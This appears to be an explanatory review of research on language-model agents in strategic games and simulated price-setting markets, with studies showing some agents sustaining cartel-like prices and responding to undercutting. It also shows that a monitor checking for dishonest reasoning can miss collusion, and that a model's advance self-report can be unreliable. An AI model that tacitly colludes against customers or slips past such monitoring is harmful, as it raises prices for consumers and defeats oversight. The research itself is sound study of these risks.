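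Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, argue that models reason about the game. They point out that models face opponents and histories that cannot have appeared in their training data, and that different companies' models play in distinct styles. Neither point is decisive, because a model could apply a memorized strategy such as tit for tat to a new history, and two companies can train their models differently on the same books.

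A better test changes the payoffs so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Bin Tareaf did this with twelve open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. His clearest results come from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, and people tend to reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf gave the second player 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any offer below 40. Only one model did so reliably, and it was the only one trained to reason at length. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the one people use in the ordinary game. In his repeated prisoner's dilemma, three of ten models defected in the final round even when the payoffs gave them no reason to.

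The payoff experiment by Pal and colleagues is a milder test of the same kind on larger models. GPT-5 almost stopped cooperating in the first round at *x* = 10, which is hard to explain if it was reciting a rule. Claude Sonnet 4 kept to Forgiver over ten values of *x*, which is consistent with a fixed habit from either books or later training.

Zúñiga Bolívar's study also bears on the objection, because one version of his prompt disguised the dilemma as a practical situation such as a trade negotiation. With that version, and without errors, aggressive takeovers rose from 1% to 14% with Qwen's strategies, from 2% to 18% with Kimi's, from 8% to 21% with GLM's and from 9% to 13% with DeepSeek's. The original strategies may therefore have looked safer than they were because the models recognised the textbook game. But takeovers also rose with all four models when he kept the game-theoretic wording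 and asked each model to criticise and revise its own strategies, so the disguise may not be the cause. Either way, a buyer who wants to know how an agent will negotiate should test it on negotiations.

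## Two sellers using the same model: how high prices are sustained

Two competing shops face much the same incentives as players in the prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by undercutting the other, but both earn less if both do it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) had simple learning programs set prices in a small simulated market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) later put language models into the same market. Both found prices well above the competitive level, although the sellers could not communicate. Researchers still disagree about what keeps the prices high.

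### The pricing game

Two firms sell similar products. In each period both set a price without seeing the other's, and each customer buys from firm 1, buys from firm 2 or buys nothing. The share of customers who choose firm 1 is

*q*₁ = *W*(*p*₁) / (*W*(*p*₁) + *W*(*p*₂) + *W*₀),

where *W*(*p*) = exp((*a* − *p*)/μ) and *W*₀ = exp(*a*₀/μ). Economists call this logit demand. Here *a* is the quality of the products, *a*₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how different the two products seem to customers. When μ is small, a slightly lower price attracts most of the other firm's customers. Calvano and colleagues set *a* = 2, *a*₀ = 0, μ = 0.25 and a cost of 1 per unit, so firm 1 earns (*p*₁ − 1)*q*₁ per potential customer.

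The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) derives it by setting the derivative of a firm's profit to zero, which gives *p* = 1 + 0.25/(1 − *q*). When both firms charge the same price, the solution is about 1.473. A monopolist that owned both firms would follow *p* = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2*q*) and charge about 1.925 for each product. It would charge more because it gains nothing when a customer switches from one of its products to the other. At the monopoly price, 27% of customers buy nothing, compared with 6% at the competitive price.

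The collusion index locates a firm's average profit π between these two benchmarks:

collusion index = (π − 0.223) / (0.338 − 0.223),

where 0.223 is a firm's profit at the competitive price and 0.338 its profit at the monopoly price. An index of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. Some researchers calculate the index from prices, which gives different numbers. Two firms that both charge 1.70 are halfway between the benchmark prices but already have a profit index of about 0.71. Despite its name, the index measures only the outcome and contains no information about how the firms reached it.

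### Why the monopoly price can be stable

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

If firm 2 charges the monopoly price of 1.925, firm 1 maximizes its profit in that period by charging about 1.66. This raises firm 1's profit from 0.338 to 0.412, so the monopoly price is not an equilibrium when the firms compete for only one period.

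In the repeated game, suppose both firms play a pricing version of grim. They charge 1.925 until somebody deviates, then 1.473 forever. With a discount factor δ, holding the price is worth 0.338/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 0.412 now and 0.223 in every later period. Holding is at least as good when

0.338/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.412 + 0.223δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.338) / (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.39.

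Calvano and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, far above this limit. At 0.95, holding the price is worth about 6.75 and undercutting about 4.65. Punishment would not have to be permanent, because a single period at the competitive price would cost the undercutter 0.95 × (0.338 − 0.223), or about 0.109, which is more than the 0.074 it gained. As with the folk theorem, this shows only that two patient firms could sustain the monopoly price, since charging the competitive price of 1.473 in every period is also an equilibrium.

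### Learning to price by trial and error

The agents in the 2020 study used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action from experience. Each agent could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and it remembered both prices from the previous period. That makes 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 values, one for each price in each situation. After every period the agent updated one value in the table:

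new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. An agent usually chose the price with the highest value, but sometimes explored by picking one at random. Exploration became rarer over time and eventually almost stopped.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of agents in their main experiment and stopped each run once neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. This typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. The collusion index averaged 0.85 for pairs, 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

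Impatience lowered prices, as the theory predicts. At a discount factor of 0.35 the index had dropped to 0.16, and the coarse grid of prices could account for most of what remained. But the index declined smoothly, starting well above 0.39, whereas the calculation for grim implies a sudden drop at 0.39.

The researchers then forced one agent to undercut for one period and let both agents return to their learned strategies. The other agent cut its price in the next period, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. When both agents had been charging 1.78, the other agent dropped to about 1.54 however large the undercut was. Undercutting reduced the first agent's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3 to 4%. No pair played grim. While agents still explore at random, grim would turn the first accidental price cut into a very long price war, so agents that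 resumed high prices had an advantage. Calvano and colleagues concluded that their agents had learned to collude in the economist's sense, which requires punishment as well as high prices.

### Language models in the same market

Q-learning agents take too long to train to be practical for most shops. Fish and colleagues asked whether a language model could reach high prices without any training in the market. They chose the June 2023 version of GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor.

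Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each prompt gave the agent its cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and the last 100 periods of prices with its own sales and profits. It also included the plans and insights the agent had written in the previous period, since the model has no other memory. The agent wrote its reasoning, updated its plans and insights, and then named a price. The researchers did not tell it the demand formula or that its competitor was a program, and the two agents could affect each other only through prices.

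The experiment compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different prices. The cautious prompt also told it not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The exploratory prompt instead allowed "risky or aggressive options" and noted that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Each prompt had 21 runs, seven in each of three currency units, in case the size of the numbers affected the model.

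Over the last 50 periods, prices exceeded the competitive level under both prompts. With the exploratory prompt, they averaged 1.69, and profits corresponded to a collusion index of about 0.55. The cautious prompt led to considerably higher prices, some above 1.925, and profits close to the monopoly level. Neither prompt mentioned retaliation or coordination, and a shopkeeper could easily write either one without realising that the choice would affect customers.

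Fish and colleagues also tried to lower prices by stating in the exploratory prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Prices averaged 1.685, almost the same as before. They present this as a departure from what perfectly rational agents would do, but the theory doesn't clearly predict lower prices. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers earlier profit, but 0.9 is still far above the 0.39 needed to sustain the monopoly price.

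The August 2026 version of the paper reports a repeat of the cautious-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model released two years after the original runs. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, which gives a collusion index of about 0.43. Prices therefore remained high with a much more capable model, but profits were less extreme than GPT-4's.

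Other researchers have found weaker effects. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran eight shorter sessions with GPT-5.2 and the cautious prompt. Only two reached cartel-like prices, and average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, too small a difference to rule out chance. Fish and colleagues found 1.22, so the two experiments are compatible. Garra repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The cautious prompt again led to higher prices than the exploratory prompt, and 76% of its runs ended above the competitive price. The average price under the exploratory prompt was below the competitive price. The effect of the prompt's wording has replicated better than the finding that prices are high under both prompts.

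### Inferring a strategy from prices

High prices could come from many strategies, including one that ignores the competitor. Fish and colleagues first looked for punishment in the recorded prices. They used a regression to estimate how an agent's price depended on both firms' prices in the previous period, and Garra did the same for DeepSeek. The table shows how much an agent's price changed, on average, for each unit of difference in the earlier price.

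| Model and prompt | Own last price | Competitor's last price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, cautious | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4, exploratory | 0.280 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, cautious | 0.919 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, exploratory | 0.829 | 0.165 |

With the cautious prompt, GPT-4 lowered its price by about 1 cent for every 10 cents that its competitor's price had fallen, and the reduction faded over several periods. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, and note that the response was stronger under the prompt that led to higher prices.

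A response this small would not deter undercutting, however. Suppose a firm cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 for one period and then goes back, gaining 0.074. A competitor that followed the cautious-prompt figures would lower its price by 0.027 in the next period and by less in each period after that, which would cost the undercutter only about 0.026 in total. The regression averages over many small price movements, so a sharper reaction to a large cut might not show up in it, but it provides no evidence of one.

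A positive figure in the last column doesn't have to come from punishment either. When a competitor cuts its price, a firm that cares only about today's profit should also lower its own. Tran and Yu calculate that, at prices between the competitive and monopoly levels, such a firm would lower its price by 36 to 44% of a competitor's small cut. They also gave the open model gpt-oss-20b a prompt in which only the current period's profit counted, which removes any reason to punish. The same regression still gave a figure of 0.21 for the competitor's last price. In Garra's runs, the stronger response came with the lower prices, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-4.

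### Replacing the written plan

The plans that language models write provide a second source of evidence. Fish and colleagues split GPT-4's plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. They converted each of these into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared it with reference sentences about avoiding or starting a price war. Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer in meaning to the reference sentences about avoiding one, and 60% of those 221 came from the cautious prompt.

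This is only a correlation. A recent fall in prices might lead the model both to write about price wars and to change its price, without the writing affecting the price. Fish and colleagues therefore developed a method called implantation. They returned a completed run to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and had the model choose a price again. They did this with each of three sentences, for each agent in all 42 runs, at every period from 2 to 13, for a total of 3,024 trials.

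Prices were on average 0.039 higher than in the original runs, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The increase was smaller with the cautious prompt (0.020) than with the exploratory one (0.058), perhaps because the cautious prompt had already made the agents reluctant to cut prices.

The researchers chose the new text themselves and left the market history as it was, so the history can't explain the difference. Erasing the insights is also unlikely to fully explain the higher prices. In a second experiment, the researchers erased the insights in the same way but wrote a plan that recommended undercutting, and prices fell by 0.038. The content of the plan therefore affected the price.

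It is less clear that an expectation of retaliation raised the price. All three price-war sentences also contain advice about the agent's own price, and one begins "Avoid drastic price drops". An agent that followed this advice would charge more even if it predicted nothing about its competitor. A sentence about expected retaliation that contained no pricing advice would be a better test. The experiment also measured only the next price, early in each run, so it can't show how much of the high price in periods 251 to 300 came from such plans. Fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned price wars.

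Implantation shows that changing the plan, which is part of the next period's prompt, changes the model's output. It does not show how the network gets from the implanted sentence to a price, or why GPT-4 wrote about price wars. Fish and colleagues suggest that documents about competition law in the training data might contribute, but they could not check this.

### How reliable the written reasoning is

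The text a model writes just before naming a price is weaker evidence than an implanted plan, because nobody has varied the text independently, and it may leave out whatever determined the price. Tran and Yu compared what pricing agents wrote with what they did. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it did retaliate when a competitor cut its price. Open models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses, but Tran and Yu found no sign that any of them punished price cuts. Only Qwen3-32B responded to a cut by lowering its own price more than a firm maximising current profit would, and it did so even when told to consider only the current period, which gave it no reason to punish. In a separate trading game, most messages from Qwen3-8B agents proposed acting together, but the agents never punished those that didn't join in.

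Accurate reasoning may not reveal collusion either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares the causes that agents gave for their prices with causes inferred from the prices themselves. GPT-5's account closely matched its behaviour, yet its prices stayed above the competitive level. A monitor that looks for dishonest explanations would miss such an agent, because the agent can describe exactly how it responds to a competitor without mentioning collusion.

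Asking the model in advance whether it will collude is even less reliable. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a shopkeeper into collusion, and it answered no. The model had no record of the pricing runs and had not been asked to set a price, so its answer was at best a guess about its own behaviour.

### High prices from too little exploration

Prices can also stay high because the agents never discover that undercutting pays. In that case, a seller could cut its price and keep most of the gain, which it could not do if its rival punished price cuts.

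Q-learning is prone to this failure because an agent updates only the value of the price it just charged. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that the failure can happen even when every value in the table starts at zero. Suppose that, by chance, both agents charge the same high price in every period of exploration. That price gains a positive value, while the values of all other prices stay at zero. When exploration ends, both agents keep charging the high price, though neither has punished the other or learned what a lower price would earn. The proof also applies to the competitive price, so the price they settle on depends on luck during exploration. It shows only that these outcomes have a positive probability, which may be very small.

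Agents can also reach high prices together without getting stuck so completely. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Banchio and Mantegazza describe "spontaneous coupling", in which two Q-learners make correlated errors about the value of their actions. Because each agent's profit depends on both choices, their estimates tend to rise and fall together, which can repeatedly bring them back to high prices without any threat.

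Calvano and colleagues considered this kind of explanation. Their best evidence against it is that the high prices nearly disappeared when the agents had no memory of past prices and so could not punish. If limited exploration alone were responsible, removing the memory should have mattered less. The comparison isn't perfect, because an agent without memory also has a much smaller table and can explore it more thoroughly.

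Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the forced price cuts with 1,024 newly trained pairs. As before, the other agent cut its price, both prices recovered, and a one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. When they instead forced an agent to raise its price, the other agent still cut its own in 960 pairs. This doesn't rule out punishment, since a strategy may punish every departure from the usual prices, but cutting a price in response to an increase is an odd way to discourage undercutting.

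The recovery of prices is also less informative than it looks. In 89% of pairs, the learned strategies led back to the same prices from all 225 possible situations, so prices in those pairs would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92% of their sessions and interpreted it as a robust return to cooperation. They also noticed that after a small undercut, both agents dropped their prices below the undercutting price before raising them again, which they consider hard to explain as a mechanical return to the usual prices.

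A forced one-period price cut shows only whether an agent gains by undercutting once and then resuming its old strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, neither agent can gain by switching to any other strategy, including one that plans a whole sequence of prices around the competitor's reactions. The most damaging result comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who calculated the best such strategy for each agent and found that it would raise discounted profit by 17.5% on average. At least one agent could gain in all but one of the 1,024 pairs.

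This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found an equilibrium in about half of their sessions and an average loss of only 0.2% from imperfect play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the earlier check, which they understand to have considered single deviations from the usual prices. Different training may also explain part of it. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4%, which is still far from zero but based on very few pairs. On this evidence, the Q-learners' response to price cuts makes the simplest kind of undercutting unprofitable, but limited exploration, not this response, explains why they fail to find better strategies.

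### Forcing a price cut on language models

A language model has no table of values, but it too can fail to try a profitable price. The exploratory prompt encouraged experiments and led to lower prices, as this explanation would predict. To check whether the cautious agents lacked information, Fish and colleagues asked them if undercutting usually sells more. The agents answered yes in all 20 trials, but an agent could know that a lower price attracts customers without knowing that 1.66 would earn 0.412 and 1.925 only 0.338. A more direct test would be to give the agent those two figures and see whether it still held its price.

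Tran and Yu tested for punishment by making two copies of a market in the middle of a run. They forced an agent in one copy to cut its price by 10% for one period and left the other copy unchanged. Where possible, both copies used the same random numbers, so any later difference in the competitor's price came from the cut. They compared the competitor's response with what a firm maximising current profit would do.

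Two small agents trained from the same model, Qwen3-0.6B, show why high prices alone don't reveal how sellers will respond to undercutting. One learned against a competitor that copied its last price, and the other against a competitor that kept undercutting. Paired with a copy of itself, each agent charged about twice its cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But copies of the agent trained against the price-copier ignored a 10% cut, so undercutting them was profitable. Copies of the agent trained against the undercutter matched the cut in full, so undercutting them lost money. This protection appeared in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

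GPT-5.2 also matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a firm maximising current profit would have followed only 37% of it. When Tran and Yu told GPT-5.2 to consider only the current period, it responded less strongly. These results are much better evidence of punishment than the regression, although the measured effect on the undercutter's profit was too noisy to show that the cut was unprofitable. GPT-5.2's response didn't guarantee high prices, since six of its eight sessions never reached cartel-like levels. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so it is unknown how the agents in the original 42 runs would have responded to a large price cut.

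## Sellers using different models: which outcome is reached

Two patient sellers can sustain the competitive price, the monopoly price or almost anything between, so high prices alone are weak support for the theory. A more demanding test is to change something about one seller, use the theory to predict how prices will respond, and then run the experiment. Such differences between sellers also matter in practice, because competing shops rarely use the same software with the same settings.

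### Unequal patience and unequal data

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, started from a model of two sellers that play the pricing version of grim. The sellers can choose only between a collusive price and the competitive price. Let *g* be the extra profit from undercutting for one period, *L* the profit lost in each period of punishment, and ρ the chance that the rival detects the cut. A seller keeps to the collusive price only if its discount factor is at least

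*g* / (*g* + ρ*L*).

In the two-firm market of the previous section, *g* is 0.074 and *L* is 0.115 at the monopoly price. The formula gives the earlier 0.39 if the rival always notices, and 0.87 if it notices one time in ten. Both sellers have to pass this test, so collusion should be weaker if either seller is impatient or can't see its rival's prices.

To test these predictions, Keppo and colleagues put a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, into that market. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, either 0.95 (patient) or 0 (short-sighted), and up to 100 periods of history. They ran each pairing ten times. A run stopped when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

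| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |

All the differences are in the predicted direction, but their sizes don't match the prediction. A seller with a discount factor of 0 fails the test at every collusive price, so the second pair should have ended at the competitive price.

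The restriction to two prices may explain this error. If the patient seller can hold any steady price and the short-sighted one always chooses the most profitable reply, the patient seller does best at about 1.64 and its rival replies with about 1.55. The patient seller then earns 0.237 per period, a little more than the 0.223 it would earn at the competitive price, while its rival earns about 0.295. Economists call this price leadership. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller averaged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60, so the explanation fits the leader's price closely and the follower's less well. This explanation came after the result, so it is an interpretation rather than a successful prediction.

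The theory also predicts that missing price data will weaken collusion only if the seller fails to infer its rival's price cuts from its own sales. At a discount factor of 0.95, the formula allows the monopoly price as long as the rival detects at least about 3.4% of cuts. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can still see its own sales. If the rival cut its price from 1.925 to 1.66, the seller's profit would drop from 0.338 to 0.201, which should be easy to notice. The seller may have failed to make this inference in the run described in detail. Without price data, it stayed at 1.60, while its rival tried 1.65, got no response and settled at 1.55.

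### The same test on a second model

Keppo and colleagues repeated these comparisons with GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. The average price was 2.31 with two patient agents, 2.00 with a patient agent and a short-sighted one, and 2.09 with two agents that had unequal data. The researchers report that their main findings carry over, because prices were again lower when the sellers differed.

Profits suggest the opposite conclusion. The monopoly price in this market is 1.925, so even a cartel would earn more by charging less than 2.31. If both sellers charge 2.31, each earns about 0.239, a collusion index of only 0.14. At 2.00, each earns about 0.333, an index of 0.96. Making one agent short-sighted therefore brought the pair much closer to the monopoly outcome. Customers gained from the lower price, but the theory explains high prices by the extra profit they bring, and the two patient agents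 earned hardly any extra profit.

Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents charged about 1.05, barely above cost. Against a rival charging that price, a seller maximizing only current profit would earn more than three times as much by charging about 1.33. Instructing agents to avoid collusion pushed prices just as low in three of the four pairings, including the one with two patient agents. None of these prices is a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game, so the agents were not simply becoming more competitive in the economist's sense.

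### Results outside the two-seller model

Keppo and colleagues also tried changes that their model doesn't cover, such as adding sellers. They measured every result against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last two columns use the correct benchmark for each market.

| Patient sellers | Price | Reported increase | Competitive price for that number | Increase over it |
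|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Economists have long expected collusion to become harder as sellers are added. The drop from three sellers to five fits that expectation, but the rise from two to three does not. Three sellers settled on 2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three, but it is also a round number, so they may have reached it without calculating it. With five sellers, prices never settled. The 15% figure is based on the lowest price in the final period, so the average price was probably further above the competitive level.

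Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version barely changed the average price, which was 1.78, but the pair took 458 periods to settle instead of 195. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as the leader because it kept a steadier price early on. But by the end of the run they describe, it was charging 1.75, less than the smaller model's 1.80.

Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient language model with a Q-learning agent that had trained against another Q-learner. The lowest price in the final period averaged 1.51 when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 when it was still learning. They conclude that mixing the two prevents collusion entirely, because no run met their test for settled prices. But that test requires the sellers' prices to stay within 5% of each other for 100 periods, which can hardly happen while one agent is still trying random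 prices. The 1.58 average is also as high as the average with unequal data, which they count as weakened collusion.

### Four vendors' models in one market

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) varied only the model. Four firms competed in the same kind of market, each run by one of four cheap models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano or DeepSeek Flash) with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The models received a shortened version of the cautious prompt that Fish and colleagues had used, the last 20 periods of prices, and their own short notes. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods each.

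With four firms, the monopoly price is harder to sustain in theory. Each firm earns 0.201 at the monopoly price of 2.05 and 0.0815 at the competitive price of 1.33. If three firms charge 2.05, the fourth does best at about 1.61, where it earns about 0.355. With grim punishments, holding the monopoly price is worthwhile only if the discount factor satisfies

δ ≥ (0.355 − 0.201) / (0.355 − 0.0815) ≈ 0.56,

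compared with 0.39 for two firms. The undercutter now takes customers from three rivals instead of one. For five firms the limit is about 0.62. All these limits are well below 0.95, so patience alone can't explain why prices fell in the five-seller markets of Keppo and colleagues. Lee's prompt contained no discount factor, only a goal of long-run profit and an unknown number of periods, so for these agents the theory gives no definite prediction.

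The table shows results from the last 50 periods. The third column averages the collusion indices that these models reached in markets where every seller used the same model. Lee counted a run as settled if a price changed in at most five of the last 50 periods.

| Firms | Collusion index | Average of the models' own markets | Average price | Settled runs of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
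| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

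In their own markets, Claude and Gemini captured about three quarters of the extra profit that monopoly pricing offers, DeepSeek a quarter and GPT none. GPT's index was negative because prices in 14 of its 20 runs drifted far above the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because it competed. Both firms and customers were worse off in those runs than under a cartel. The same model almost always defected in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, so anyone who took that result as a sign of competitiveness would have predicted its pricing wrongly.

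Lee expected mixed markets to collude less, because sellers that share a way of deciding should find it easier to anticipate one another. Collusion averaged 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the single-model markets, but chance could easily produce that difference. Markets with Gemini tended to collude more than the average of their models' own markets, and markets with Claude but not Gemini tended to collude less. By Lee's main test, none of the individual differences is conclusive after correction for the number of comparisons. The effect of mixing Gemini with GPT changed sign between the first ten runs and the last ten. The clearest case is the market with one firm using each model, where collusion was lower in both halves of the experiment.

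The agents' opening prices help explain these outcomes. Gemini opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50 in every run, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing theirs. Prices usually stayed at that level to the end. This pattern plausibly explains which equilibrium the agents reach, a question the folk theorem leaves open, but Lee did not test whether the final prices were equilibria. Some final prices clearly weren't chosen for profit. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, all four firms stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit.

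### One restless seller and one generous one

Lee also expected markets with more kinds of model to settle less often. Mixed markets without GPT settled about as often as single-model ones, in 50 of 60 runs compared with 52 of 60. When two of the four firms used GPT, only 6 of 60 runs settled. GPT's notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other firms' prices. It therefore kept moving its price slightly towards its rivals' prices, they responded to each change as new information, and GPT adjusted its price again.

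In the mixed markets, firms running different models earned different profits. Where two models each ran two firms, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the market with one firm of each kind, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, so the order isn't quite as consistent as Lee suggests. Prices were highest in markets with Gemini, but Gemini earned the least of the three models that settled.

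The market of two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms shows why. Gemini's price averaged 1.85 and DeepSeek's 1.79. At those prices, each Gemini firm earns about 0.167 per period and each DeepSeek firm about 0.197, because DeepSeek's lower price attracts enough extra customers to outweigh its lower margin. This difference in profit is a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Gemini could have eliminated it by matching DeepSeek's price, but after period 30 it cut its price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time.

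Theories of price leadership describe this pattern, in which a leader keeps the price up and loses some customers while followers charge slightly less and sell more. The seller responsible for high prices may therefore not be the one that profits most from them, which makes it harder to assign blame by looking at profits.

Those theories don't explain why DeepSeek didn't undercut further. A DeepSeek firm could have earned about 30% more by charging 1.51 if the other three firms had kept their prices the same. Perhaps it expected a large cut to provoke a stronger response than a small one, or perhaps it never calculated what 1.51 would earn. Forced price cuts like those in Tran and Yu's experiment could distinguish between these explanations, but Lee did not include them.

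### Regret, and why many learners end near the competitive price

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, mostly used a harsher market, where firms sell identical products and the cheapest one gets every customer. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, no customer pays more than 0.36, and most agents choose from 21 evenly spaced prices. Because of the gaps between these prices, the competitive region for two firms covers the lowest three prices, from 0.100 to 0.126.

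Standard learning algorithms usually end up there, and regret helps explain why. A seller's regret is the extra profit it would have earned by pricing differently against the prices its rival actually charged. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions. External regret is the gain from charging the best single price in every period. Swap regret is the gain from the best rule for replacing each price the seller used with another, such as "whenever I charged 0.30, charge 0.29 instead". An algorithm has no regret of a given kind if the average gain per period shrinks to zero over time.

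For example, suppose units cost nothing, no customer pays more than 1, and two sellers always charge the same price and split the customers equally. The price varies between 0.368 and 1, and the chance that it is above any level *p* in that range is 0.368/*p*. It averages 0.736, so each seller earns 0.368 on average. If one seller had always charged 0.50, it would have been cheaper 73.6% of the time and earned 0.50 × 0.736 = 0.368. At 0.80, it would have been cheaper 46% of the time and again earned 0.368. No fixed price does better, so neither seller has any external regret. But a seller that had charged slightly less than the shared price each time would have won every customer and almost doubled its profit, so both have large swap regret.

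Joint play in which no player has external regret is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If no player has swap regret either, it is a correlated equilibrium. Players' choices can be correlated in both, whereas in a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game each player randomises independently.

Maiti and colleagues prove that in every correlated equilibrium of this kind of market, each of two sellers with equal costs earns at most the margin of a single price step. A seller that charges more than a couple of steps above cost while its rival charges the same or less could gain by replacing that price with a lower one, so only prices near cost can be part of an equilibrium. Two algorithms without swap regret must therefore end near the competitive price. Having no external regret doesn't guarantee this. With two sellers, one algorithm without swap regret isn't always enough to bring prices down,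 but with three or more sellers, two such algorithms are enough.

Regret doesn't account for retaliation because it is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed. Two sellers that keep the monopoly price to avoid a price war would both have large regret, even though neither would gain by undercutting the other. An algorithm that eliminates swap regret can't stay in such an arrangement indefinitely. A later section describes how regret can be used in audits.

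Bichler and colleagues had seven standard algorithms play in all 28 possible pairs for 10 million periods. In 25 pairs, prices ended in the competitive region. The clearest exception was the pair of UCB agents, which ended near the ceiling, at 0.343. UCB always picks the price with the highest optimistic estimate of its profit. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that maximises reward over time, reached competitive prices in five of its seven pairings, so a long-run goal doesn't by itself produce high prices. Algorithms that learned only from their own profits could take very long to reach the competitive region, typically about 640,000 periods, which is more than 70 years for a shop that changes its prices once an hour.

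### The same model with different information

The main language model in Bichler and colleagues' study was Gemini 3 Flash. They deployed it in several ways, two of which produced opposite results in this market. One agent, set up much like those in Fish and colleagues' experiments, received up to 100 periods of raw history, including its rival's prices, and chose one price each period. The other received only a summary of how each of its own prices had performed. Every 25 or 50 periods, it assigned probabilities to the 21 possible prices, and the software drew prices using those probabilities.

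Two copies of the raw-history agent kept prices high and left customers 15% of the total gains from trade, which corresponds to an average price of about 0.32. Two copies of the summary agent moved down to the lowest few prices and left customers 95%. The 50-period version had the same profit-focused instructions as the raw-history agent, so those instructions can't explain the difference.

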